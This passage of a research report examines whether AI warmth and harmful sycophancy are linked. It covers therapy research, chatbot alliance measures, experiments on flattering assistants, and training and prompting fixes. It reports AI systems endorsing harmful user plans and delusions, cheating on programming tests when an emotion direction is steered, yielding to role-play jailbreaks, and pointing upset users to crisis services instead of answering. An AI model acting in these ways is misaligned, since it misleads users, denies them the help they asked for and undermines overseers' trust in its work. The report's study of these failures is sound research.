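Many ruptures begin with a misunderstanding or a clumsy remark, so a rupture is not the same as a useful challenge. But this research does show that a relationship can survive open disagreement and that therapy can continue afterwards. It also classes some kinds of agreement as a problem. If an assistant approves of Dana's plan so as not to upset her, it has withdrawn from the work much as the appeasing client does, even if the conversation sounds friendly.

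### Accepting a feeling while challenging a plan

Marsha Linehan developed dialectical behaviour therapy (DBT) for people who are chronically suicidal or harm themselves. She found that a treatment focused only on change made these clients feel criticised, while one focused only on acceptance left them in as much danger as before. DBT therapists therefore combine the two, often in the same sentence. Their main tool for acceptance is validation, which means telling clients what is understandable about their reaction.

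Linehan limits validation to what is valid. Cutting oneself may bring quick relief from unbearable feelings, so a therapist can say that the urge makes sense given what the client is going through. The therapist doesn't call cutting a good solution, because it works against the life the client wants. The warm reply that challenged Dana likewise accepts her exhaustion without accepting her plan.

Motivational interviewing is a gentler approach, which William Miller and Stephen Rollnick first developed for people with drinking problems. It is based on the observation that people who are in two minds tend to defend whichever side the other person attacks, so a client will often argue for drinking if the counsellor argues for sobriety. The counsellor instead asks open questions, listens for anything the client says in favour of change, and reflects it back. If Dana mentioned, while complaining,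 that she misses her Friday dinners with one friend, a counsellor could say, "You're exhausted by most of them, and you miss Fridays," and then ask about Fridays.

That reply contains no disagreement, so a test for explicit criticism might mark it as sycophantic. It still works against the plan, because the counsellor has chosen which of Dana's remarks to build on. If an assistant used the same technique carelessly and reflected only her complaints, it would sound just as attentive while helping her talk herself into isolation.

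An AI that uses a therapeutic method won't necessarily have the judgement to use it well. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI agents as therapists in 369 simulated sessions of motivational interviewing for alcohol problems. The 15 simulated patients had feelings and beliefs that changed in response to what the therapist said. Failures included validating a patient's delusions and failing to calm a suicidal patient.

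Human therapists make this mistake too. Clinicians call it collusion when a therapist and a client tacitly avoid something painful. Suppose a client drinks heavily and gets irritated whenever the subject comes up. The therapist is afraid of losing him, so she keeps the conversation on his difficult boss. The sessions are pleasant and the client feels understood, but he keeps drinking. The therapist may know how to raise the subject, but she avoids it because doing so brings an immediate reward.

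In collusion, the therapist's kindness and silence look more like two habits with a shared reward than a single disposition. Kindness doesn't force the silence, since other therapists are just as kind and do speak up. But wanting to protect the bond constantly tempts therapists to stay silent, and they rely on training and supervision by colleagues to resist.

### What alliance questionnaires for chatbots measure

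People quickly report strong alliances with chatbots. *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)* (Beatty, Malik and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 1,205 users of the mental health app Wysa who had symptoms of anxiety or depression. Within five days of installing it, they rated the alliance 3.64 out of 5 on average, and the bond 3.98. The alliance score was higher three days later, but only 226 people answered the second time, and those who disliked the app had probably stopped using it. At least one of the researchers was affiliated with the company that makes Wysa.

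The studies used a short form of the Working Alliance Inventory, the standard questionnaire. It has 12 items, four each for bond, goals and tasks, and people rate each from 1 to 5, according to *CARE* (2026). *Can chatbots help to motivate smoking cessation?* adapted the items for a chatbot called Roby. One bond item is "I feel that Roby appreciates me", and one goal item covers whether Roby and the user "are working towards mutually agreed upon goals".

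If Dana filled in this questionnaire on the night her assistant endorsed her plan, she could report that she feels appreciated, that they agree on a goal (getting free of her friends) and a task (writing the farewell messages), and that she is clearer about how she might change. An assistant that goes along with everything could therefore get full marks on all three parts of the scale. Human therapists could in principle do the same, but their training and professional duties make them less likely to simply adopt whatever goal the client proposes. The usual checks on the questionnaire don't address this problem. *Engagement, Satisfaction, and Therapeutic Alliance With an AI Conversational Agent for Parents* cites evidence that the items are consistent with each other and that scores correlate with those on another alliance questionnaire, but a colluding therapist might also do well on that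 one.

Some researchers use scales that distinguish warmth from alliance even less well. *Large Language Model-Powered Conversational Agent Delivering Problem-Solving Therapy (PST) for Family Caregivers* (2025) measured alliance with four items. The one about goals measures whether the session focused on what the user wanted to talk about, and another measures overall satisfaction. In *Preference Tree Optimization* (2026), a language model rates an AI therapist on 13 items under the heading "working alliance". They cover whether the therapist seemed to understand the client, shared its feelings and was a "warm" partner, but none covers agreed goals or tasks. A developer who trained a model on these alliance scores would be rewarding warmth.

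Users may care about more than the bond. *Like a Therapist, But Not* (2026) analysed Reddit posts about using AI for mental health and compared each part of the alliance with how positive the writer was about the AI. On a scale where 0 is no association and 1 is a perfect one, the figure was 0.93 for tasks, 0.79 for goals and 0.12 for the bond. Posts that combined a strong bond with negative feelings often described addiction or emotional dependence. The first two figures are probably inflated, because someone who writes that the AI helped with a problem is both expressing a positive opinion and reporting a suitable task. The weak result for the bond is more informative, because it suggests that people can feel close to an AI without being glad of it.

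A better measure would need information that the user can't supply. Steenstra and colleagues point out that painful feelings can be a necessary part of getting better, so neither comfort nor discomfort in a session shows whether it helped. Clinicians could read the conversation and judge whether the assistant ever questioned a plan that should have been questioned. Researchers could also check whether the user kept talking after a disagreement, so that the measure covers repair.

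### How agreement changes people's judgement

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the best-known experiments on how flattering assistants affect people, published in *Science* as *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, approved of what a user had done or proposed to do. The models responded to 11,587 messages, including ordinary requests for advice, accounts of quarrels in which a Reddit forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and statements about harmful acts such as forging a signature.

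The main result is that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The Decoder reproduces the chart for the advice questions, in which humans approved 39% of the time and the models' rates were 38 to 55 percentage points higher. The 49% therefore appears to be a gap in percentage points rather than a relative increase, which would mean the average model approved about 87% of the time, more than twice as often as people. These rates count only replies that took a clear side, which the typical model did for 885 of the 3,027 advice questions. The models also approved of the writer's behaviour in 51% of the forum quarrels and of 47% of the harmful acts.

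Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels and read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or said they were in the wrong. In the third, they recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how approval, compared with disapproval, changed their answers on seven-point scales.

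| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, tone also varied | 804 | +2.07 (62%) | −1.34 (28%) |
| Imagined quarrel, supposed source also varied | 801 | +1.55 (43%) | −1.04 (21%) |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

Repairing the relationship meant apologising, trying to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour. In letters to the other person, 75% of participants who had met with disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had met with approval. The effects were smaller when the conflict was real, perhaps because people already had firm views about it. The researchers measured intentions and didn't check later whether anyone had made up with the other person.

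Participants nevertheless rated the approving replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted the model more when it gave them, and were 13% more willing to return to it with similar questions. This preference is clearer than in most datasets used to train reward models, which fits the conjecture that people favour agreement more when the problem is their own.

The first experiment also varied the tone of the replies. Half were warm, informal and human-sounding, and the other half were neutral and machine-like. Tone made no significant difference to whether participants thought they were right or wanted to repair the relationship. A cold endorsement of Dana's plan could mislead her as much as a warm one, so making the assistant colder without changing its advice would not have protected her. The experiment measured how tone affects readers, so it can't show whether a model that writes warmly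 is more likely to endorse the plan.

Another weakness is that the comparison replies disapproved of the participants' behaviour, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more willing to apologise, rather than approval making them less willing. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies, but participants often took those as approval.

### Agreement can itself feel warm

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,075 people, using assistants that all ran on GPT-4o and had the same instructions about tone. One assistant supported the user's views, and a neutral one gave several perspectives without taking a side. Some of the experiments included a third that questioned the user's reasoning.

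In one experiment, 391 people discussed a personal problem with either the agreeing or the neutral assistant. Those who used the agreeing one felt that they had received more emotional support (by 0.54 standard deviations) and more recognition of their strengths (by 0.73), but no more useful information. Part of what people experience as warmth may be agreement. If so, warmth and compliance could go together in users' ratings even when a model produces them separately, and an assistant that challenges people would seem colder even if its manner stayed the same. However, the two assistants may have differed slightly in tone, because the researchers removed validating language from the neutral replies in a second step, which could also have removed some kindness.

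After short conversations with each of the three assistants, 54.6% of 500 people preferred to continue with the agreeing one. They tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice. Nearly half chose one of the other two, so some people want balance or challenge.

The longest experiment lasted three weeks and covered topics close to Dana's situation. One group of the 1,364 participants had no AI, and the others had 12 conversations with an assistant about things like ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where simple approval could do harm. People with the agreeing assistant reported stronger intentions to follow its advice. They also became slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than people with the neutral assistant (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent as much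 time with others.

Users felt more understood as the weeks went by, even though the assistant retained nothing from one conversation to the next. So a user's sense of closeness can grow while the model stays the same. This complicates the stories of people who came to harm after months of intimate talk, because a user's deepening bond needn't mean that the assistant had become more compliant.

In an additional test with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that a single conversation with the agreeing assistant did not make people blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one. The two studies measured different outcomes, and a person can feel more in the right without blaming anyone else more. Still, finding no effect against a neutral baseline makes it more likely that disapproval produced part of the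 difference in the experiments by Cheng's team.

Warmth and agreement don't always reinforce each other. In Sun and Wang's *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), 224 people discussed self-driving cars with an assistant that was either complimentary or neutral, and that either moved towards their opinion or kept a balanced position. When the assistant was complimentary, moving towards the user's opinion made it seem less authentic and reduced trust. When its manner was neutral, the same shift made it seem more authentic and increased trust. People are apparently more suspicious of agreement when it comes with compliments. In the first experiment by Cheng and colleagues, approval likewise raised participants' trust in the assistant's integrity less when the tone was warm. These findings give little reassurance about Dana, because a lonely user may be less guarded than someone chatting about cars.

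### From therapists to assistants

Good therapists show that warmth and challenge can coexist in a conversation, and even in a single reply, but not that present training gives assistants both. Therapists work under conditions that most assistants lack. A client enters therapy expecting some discomfort and agrees on a goal, which the therapist can appeal to when the client's plan would defeat it. Dana has never told her assistant what she wants from their evenings together, apart from company. Moore and colleagues argued in their 2025 paper on stigma that a therapeutic alliance also requires human qualities, such as having an identity and something at stake.

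Time may be the most important difference. A therapist can accept a tense session because later sessions allow time for repair. People who compare replies for training often judge a single answer or a short exchange. They would see Dana feel hurt when the assistant questions her plan, but not the conversation two weeks later in which she is glad that it did. Training on such judgements could favour agreement even if users would later prefer to have been challenged.

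## Training and other fixes

If warmth and harmful compliance are a single disposition, an assistant trained to challenge plans like Dana's should become colder. Any fix can test this if someone measures both warmth and harmful compliance before and after it. Developers often report only harmful compliance, as OpenAI did after training its models for long conversations about suicide.

### Subtracting the reward for agreement

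If the reward is too high for replies that agree with the user, a developer can subtract the excess, and Shapira and colleagues derived how much to subtract. They require only that training not make the assistant agree with false claims more often than before. Of the policies that meet this condition, they choose the one closest, by KL divergence, to the policy ordinary training would have produced.

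The solution is ordinary training with an amount λ subtracted from the reward of every agreeing reply. The size of λ depends on m₁ and m₀, the average weights exp(βr) that training gives to agreeing replies and to the rest. Subtracting λ from the reward multiplies every agreeing reply's weight by exp(−βλ), which lowers their average to m₁ × exp(−βλ). Agreement stays at its old rate when this equals m₀, so:

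λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀)

If m₁ is already smaller than m₀, training reduces agreement without help and the penalty is zero.

In the earlier worked example, agreeing replies got a reward of 1.0 and corrections got 0.6. The ratio m₁ / m₀ is exp(0.4β) and its logarithm is 0.4β, so λ is 0.4 at any strength of training. Subtracting 0.4 from the reward for agreeing replies leaves both kinds of reply at 0.6, so the assistant still agrees 20% of the time after training. Without the penalty, it would agree 65% of the time at β = 5.

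The right penalty usually differs from the gap between the average rewards. Suppose again that agreeing replies always earn 1, while one correction in twenty earns 3 and the others earn 0. The average gap is 0.85, but at β = 1 the formula gives a penalty of only 0.33. Subtracting the full 0.85 would lower agreement from 20% to about 13%. At β = 2, the few corrections that earn 3 are enough to keep agreement from rising, so no penalty is needed.

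By the same arithmetic, the penalty would reduce warmth only slightly. In an earlier example, 30% of warm replies and 10% of cold ones agreed with the user, and rewarding warmth alone raised agreement from 20% to 28%. A penalty of 0.08 brings agreement back to 20%, while the share of warm replies falls from 88% to 87%. The loss is small because the model can already write plenty of warm corrections, and training favours those. If a real model became much colder under such a penalty, the likely reason would be that warmth and agreement share parameters, which the formula leaves out.

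Nobody has yet trained a model with this exact penalty. Shapira and colleagues cite a cruder version from 2024. Papadatos and Freedman subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward and got less sycophantic answers from best-of-N sampling. A separate penalty for every message would take a lot of resources and might not carry over to new messages, so Shapira's team also derived a single penalty for all false claims. It holds agreement steady only on average, so it will be too strong for some messages and too weak for others.

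### Penalties that ignore the truth

The penalty is meant to apply only when the user's message conveys something false. The measure of agreement doesn't show whether it does, so the developer has to supply that information. Suppose a developer instead subtracts 0.4 from the reward for every agreeing reply. Suppose also that a user says something true, that the original reward favours neither agreeing nor disagreeing, and that the assistant agreed 80% of the time before training. At β = 5, training lowers that rate to 35%.

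Buchan's steering experiment had a milder form of this problem. Steering reduced deference, but it also made the model less likely to affirm true statements, such as that vaccines don't cause autism and that the Moon landing was real. A test of only false statements would not have revealed this, because the model already rejected nearly all of them.

Dana's plan is a harder case because no fact settles whether she should leave her friends. Someone would have to decide which plans deserve the penalty, and if they chose carelessly, the assistant would argue with people who have good reasons to leave. Detecting agreement is also difficult. Shapira and colleagues point out that users often imply their position, that a neutral reply can resemble mild endorsement, and that a model trained against an imperfect detector may exploit its mistakes. For example, the model might stop telling Dana she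 is right but still write her farewell messages.

### Changing the comparisons and the rubrics

Developers could also change the data used to determine the reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest recruiting a more representative range of raters and sorting the existing comparisons by subject, whether the user's claim is valid, and how open the user seems to disagreement. Developers could then give more weight to cases where correction is needed. When most users in a dataset are right, raters have good reason to prefer agreement, but a model may learn the simpler rule that agreement is rewarded. Adding examples in which agreement gets the lower rating would make that rule less useful for earning reward.

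The same rebalancing won't suit every dataset. As the stakes for the user rose from low to high, the tendency of preferred answers to be more agreeable grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena, but shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. Adding high-stakes comparisons from Chatbot Arena could therefore make a model more compliant in high-stakes conversations. Bhattacharjee's team did not train a model on rebalanced data. Cleaning the data may not be enough either. *FIGS* cites two studies from 2026, one using preference optimisation and the other supervised fine-tuning, in which carefully filtered data still produced sycophancy.

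Rewriting the rubrics of automated judges has so far had small effects. In the experiment with 20 values, rubrics that favoured the opposite of each value reduced inappropriate agreement by only about 1 percentage point compared with a neutral judge. Such a small reduction may not be worth it if favouring the opposite of supportiveness also makes the model less kind. A more promising rubric would score kindness and agreement separately, with one criterion for acknowledging that Dana is worn out and another for questioning her plan. The experiment didn't test a rubric like this, so it can't show how well it would work.

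Bhattacharjee and colleagues also propose withholding or rewriting a user's profile when a question calls for correction. A matching profile mattered a lot in their tests, so this could help without changing the assistant's tone. But if the assistant had forgotten Dana, she might well find it less caring.

### Training on warm replies and honest ones

The data experiments by Shi and colleagues come closest to a direct test because they measured empathy and honesty in the same models. The researchers made three versions of a set of 15,870 conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT. In one they kept the original replies, in another they rewrote every reply to be warm, and in the third they matched the tone to the subject, so only some replies were warm.

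The table shows results for three open models of about 8 billion parameters. The empathy score comes from a language model's ratings of answers to mental health questions. The honesty test measures whether the model's answers under pressure contradict the beliefs it otherwise states. The last column shows how often the model avoided the sycophantic option in a forced choice.

| Model | Replies used in training | Empathy score | Honest under pressure | Avoided sycophancy |
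|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | No further training | 3.47 | 50% | 3.7% |
| Llama 3.1 | Original | 3.25 | 34% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.1 | Warm | 4.28 | 42% | 3.6% |
| Llama 3.1 | Matched tone | 3.36 | 70% | 5.3% |
| Qwen3 | No further training | 3.95 | 31% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3 | Original | 3.04 | 63% | 4.1% |
| Qwen3 | Warm | 4.00 | 65% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3 | Matched tone | 3.16 | 68% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No further training | 3.55 | 68% | 4.3% |
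| DeepSeek-R1 | Original | 3.19 | 42% | 2.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Warm | 4.49 | 57% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Matched tone | 3.32 | 72% | 3.9% |

The fairest comparison is between training on the warm replies and training on the original ones, since the conversations are the same. Training on the warm replies raised the empathy score by about a point or more in every model. Honesty under pressure was also 2 to 15 points higher, and sycophancy barely changed. If warmth and harmful compliance were a single disposition, the warmer models should have been more compliant. But the models already chose the sycophantic option more than 93% of the time before this training, so they had little room to get worse.

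A second experiment is less favourable to warmth. Shi and colleagues built a smaller dataset of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests more closely, and GPT-4o wrote two sets of replies to the same prompts. One set was warm throughout. The other matched tone to the prompt, with direct replies for mathematics and law, professional ones for medicine and safety, firm ones for prompts that invited sycophancy, and warm ones only for emotional support. Training on the all-warm set reduced honesty under pressure by 9 to 23 points in all three models. The models trained on matched tones scored 7 to 29 points higher on honesty than the all-warm models, and almost the same on empathy in the mental health questions.

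This could mean that indiscriminate warmth teaches a model to give way. Or GPT-4o may have given way more often itself when told to be warm with a user who wanted agreement, and so written worse training examples. This smaller set had no neutral version to help decide between these explanations. Matching the tone also had some drawbacks when the researchers used other measures of empathy. On everyday and factual questions, Llama scored higher than before on all six main measures, but Qwen3 scored lower on five of them.

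The gains against sycophancy itself were small. In the best case, Llama avoided the sycophantic option 9.6% of the time, up from 3.7%.

The "firm" examples in this set are not warm, so the experiment did not train the reply Dana needs, which is kind to her but opposes her plan. Cheung and Yang's rewritten conversations, in which a calm, warm assistant answered blunt users, were closer to that reply and had mixed results. A cleaner test would train one model on warm disagreement and another on the same disagreement in a neutral tone. Character training could also use pairs in which the better answer disagrees warmly and the worse one comforts Dana by endorsing her plan.

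### Rewarding warmth and accuracy together

Shi and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5 7B using reinforcement learning, with a reward centred on empathy and smaller terms for length and general quality. The model became more empathetic, but it also became less honest under pressure, recalled fewer facts and was slightly more sycophantic. This was one run of one model, and the researchers call it preliminary, but the result is what the single-disposition hypothesis predicts.

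We would also expect this result if the reward simply left out accuracy. The researchers propose a joint reward for empathy and correctness as future work, and the theory suggests it could succeed. In the invented model described earlier, warm and cold replies agree with a false belief equally often, 20% of the time. If the reward adds 0.4 for warmth and 0.4 for correcting the false belief, training at β = 5 produces a model that is warm in 88% of its replies and agrees in only 3%. If a real model given both rewards could improve on one only by getting worse on the other, that would be much stronger evidence of a shared disposition than the empathy-only run.

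Any such reward should also cover ordinary help for people who are upset. When Shi and colleagues added emotional remarks to test questions, Llama's accuracy on medical reasoning fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes pointed users to crisis services instead of answering. Training on the smaller set reduced the drop to about 4 points. The same remarks made models slightly less sycophantic and more honest under pressure, which conflicts with the finding by Ibrahim's team that users' sadness made warm models less accurate. The two groups used different models and tests, so we can't safely assume that a sad user always gets a more compliant answer.

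### Teaching a model to ignore a cue

Before 2025, a common remedy was fine-tuning on synthetic examples in which the user's opinion gave no clue to the right answer. Fixed sets of examples go out of date, and answers written by an older model can make a newer one worse. In consistency training, the model supplies its own examples. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) explains that a sycophantic model often gives the right answer when the user's opinion is absent, so it can learn to give the same answer when the opinion is present.

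Suppose the clean question is "What is 2 + 2?" and the second version adds that the user likes the answer 5. The developer records the model's answer to the clean question, y, and trains the model to give it in response to the version with the cue:

loss = −log π(y | question with the cue)

The loss is small when the model is likely to repeat its clean answer. A variant works on the model's activations instead of its words. It penalises the squared difference between the activations on the two versions, over the text at the end that both share.

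Irpan and colleagues first tested whether such a fix could work through activations. When they copied activations from the clean question into the version with the cue, Gemma 2 2B avoided sycophancy 86% of the time, up from 49%. They then trained four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both methods reduced sycophancy about equally, and accuracy on the ordinary questions held steady or rose. Training on answers from an older model usually reduced sycophancy less and resulted in lower accuracy.

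This shows that developers can reduce agreement with false claims without a general loss of ability. It is weak evidence about warmth, because the tests were multiple-choice questions, which leave no room for tone. Consistency training also doesn't teach a model anything new. If the model would endorse Dana's plan even when she described it neutrally, the training would only make it do so more reliably. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites work in which such training worsened a model's existing misbehaviour, and other work that used it to reduce persona drift.

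The choice of cue matters even more in a personal conversation. If the clean version of Dana's message leaves out her exhaustion, the model will learn to answer as though she had never mentioned it. This would reduce both compliance and warmth, but only because the developer had treated her feelings as irrelevant. A better clean version would keep her exhaustion and remove only her wish for approval.

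### Holding the model near its trained character

The drift account suggests a different remedy, which is to stop the model from leaving the Assistant character. Lu and colleagues did this with activation capping. While the model writes, they measure how far its activations h lie along the Assistant Axis v, and intervene only if that value falls below a threshold τ:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

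Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the position along the axis, with v scaled to a length of 1. If τ is 5 and the position is 7, then 7 − 5 is positive, so the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the position is 2, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds 3v and brings the position up to 5. Capping therefore acts only when the model drifts out of character, whereas ordinary steering shifts every reply by the same amount.

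The researchers set the threshold at the 25th percentile of positions in 912,000 replies, some from the default Assistant and some from other characters. This was close to the Assistant's average. They capped 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 layers in Llama 3.3 70B, because capping a single layer had too little effect.

The main test used 1,100 prompts that told the model to play a character likely to comply with a harmful request, such as an extremist asked how to disrupt businesses. Such prompts drew harmful replies 65–89% of the time in the three models studied, compared with 0.5–4.5% for similar requests without a character. Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60%. Scores for following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence stayed about the same, and a few rose slightly.

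The researchers included the emotional intelligence test because they suspected that capping might weaken such skills. The preserved score is encouraging, but a model can understand feelings well and still write coldly. The capped replies to distressed users were still supportive. In another of these conversations, a user came to believe they were uncovering a new kind of AI mind, while their family grew worried. Without capping, Qwen told the user, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind." With capping, it discussed AI consciousness more cautiously and nudged the user towards healthier behaviour.

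These results favour persona drift over a single disposition, since the intervention reduced harm without an obvious loss of care. But the evidence is strongest for deliberate role-play, and only a handful of conversations concern emotional attachment. Even after a 60% reduction, at least a quarter of the role-play prompts would still work. The researchers chose the layers and the threshold because they gave good results on these same tests, so the effect might be smaller on new ones.

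Capping is also limited by the quality of the character it preserves. The default Llama Assistant most resembles traits such as patient, diplomatic and supportive, while Gemma's is closer to calm and methodical, so capping would preserve a different degree of warmth in each model. If the default character tends to agree with people, as the default Llama 3.1 8B did in the experiment with kind and harsh characters, capping will preserve that tendency too. Lu and colleagues say that developers need both to build a good character and to keep the model in it. They have not shown how to run capping in a commercial service, and they suggest steering during training as an alternative.

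### Steering during training, and the risk of harshness

In 2025, Chen and colleagues proposed steering with persona vectors during training to prevent unwanted changes. The developer adds the sycophancy vector to the model's activations while training it on data that might teach it to flatter. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training changes the parameters less to produce it. The developer then removes the vector, and the finished model should be less sycophantic than it would have been without the steering.

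How well this works as a fix for harmful compliance depends on what the vector contains. If the researchers extracted it from descriptions of flatterers who are also warm, it may keep the model from learning warmth too. A fair test would be to train three copies of a model on the same data, one with the sycophancy vector, one with that vector after removing any overlap with warmth, and one with no vector.

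Cruder interventions can have unwanted effects. Suppressing a pleasant emotion such as calm made Claude Sonnet 4.5 less sycophantic but also harsher. Harsher replies are not always more honest, though. Sofroniew and colleagues found that steering the model toward "angry", "afraid" or "desperate" also made its replies harsher, but the effect on sycophancy varied with the strength of the steering.

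Suppressing "calm" also made the model more likely to cheat on programming tasks. When no honest solution could pass the tests, it cheated about 65% of the time with "calm" suppressed and about 10% of the time with it strongly increased. A developer who suppressed "calm" to make Claude more critical of users would also have made it much more likely to cheat on such tasks. These broad emotional directions influence many behaviours at once, which makes them useful for finding connections between behaviours but poor tools for fixing a single fault.

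Anthropic's own training had a milder effect on Claude's manner. When a user called it the wisest AI they had met and "basically perfect", the pretrained version thanked the user and modestly disagreed. The finished model replied that such praise "makes me a bit uncomfortable". The second answer is no more accurate than the first, and some people would find it colder. Training a model to resist flattery can evidently affect its tone even when the user has proposed nothing harmful.

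### What prompting can do in current assistants

Most of these experiments used small or older models. *FIGS* tested eight more recent ones, including GPT-6-Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and changed only the system prompt. Another model played a user who applied pressure over five messages, adapting to each reply. In 390 scenarios, a judge looked for sycophancy. In another 110, it checked whether the assistant acknowledged what the user had shared, described it accurately and left personal decisions to the user. This report calls failures in the second group poor acknowledgement, of which coldness is the most common form.

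With an ordinary prompt, the models gave way in 26% to 64% of the sycophancy scenarios. Nearly all of these failures came after the first reply, and they were most common in conversations about family and friends. Poor acknowledgement was rare, at 5.5% or less in seven of the eight models.

A comparison of two models raises doubts that there is a single disposition. Grok 4.6 and GPT-6-Astra were almost equally sycophantic, at 26.2% and 27.4%, but Grok failed to acknowledge users properly in 26.4% of the relevant scenarios and GPT-6-Astra in only 0.9%. If resisting pressure always made a model less warm, two models that resisted it about equally well should have been about equally warm.

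The researchers then tried a prompt that put accuracy first. In four of the models, they also tried a prompt that asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth. The table shows two of those four models.

| System prompt | Gemini 3.8 Flash: sycophancy | Gemini 3.8 Flash: poor acknowledgement | GPT-6-Astra: sycophancy | GPT-6-Astra: poor acknowledgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% | 27.4% | 0.9% |
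| Accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| Accuracy and warmth | 24.9% | Under 2% | 8.2% | Under 2% |

The accuracy prompt reduced sycophancy in all eight models but increased acknowledgement failures in all eight, though only five of the increases were statistically significant. The prompt would have looked like a clear success if only sycophancy had been measured. About half of the new acknowledgement failures changed the character of the whole reply, while nearly all the remaining sycophancy was mild.

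That result is weaker evidence for a single disposition than it looks. The accuracy prompt also asked for a neutral manner, so some of the coldness came from the models following instructions. When the researchers used an accuracy prompt that explicitly allowed warmth, acknowledgement still got worse in two of four models, which suggests that part of the link was real in those two.

The prompt that asked for both qualities is the best evidence so far that the link can be weakened. It cut sycophancy by about half or more in all four models, and acknowledgement was no worse than with the ordinary prompt. Sycophancy was still 5 to 18 points lower with the accuracy prompt, so the models were somewhat less firm when they stayed warm. The researchers wrote the combined prompt to satisfy their own scoring rules, so its advantage might shrink on a test they didn't design.

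They also warn developers against using their judge as a reward. A model trained to satisfy ten scoring rules could learn to satisfy the judge without treating people any better, so they released the test only for evaluation. The test stops after five replies and doesn't cover relationships that last many sessions. A prompt that keeps an assistant both kind and firm with a stranger for five replies might not do so with Dana after two months.
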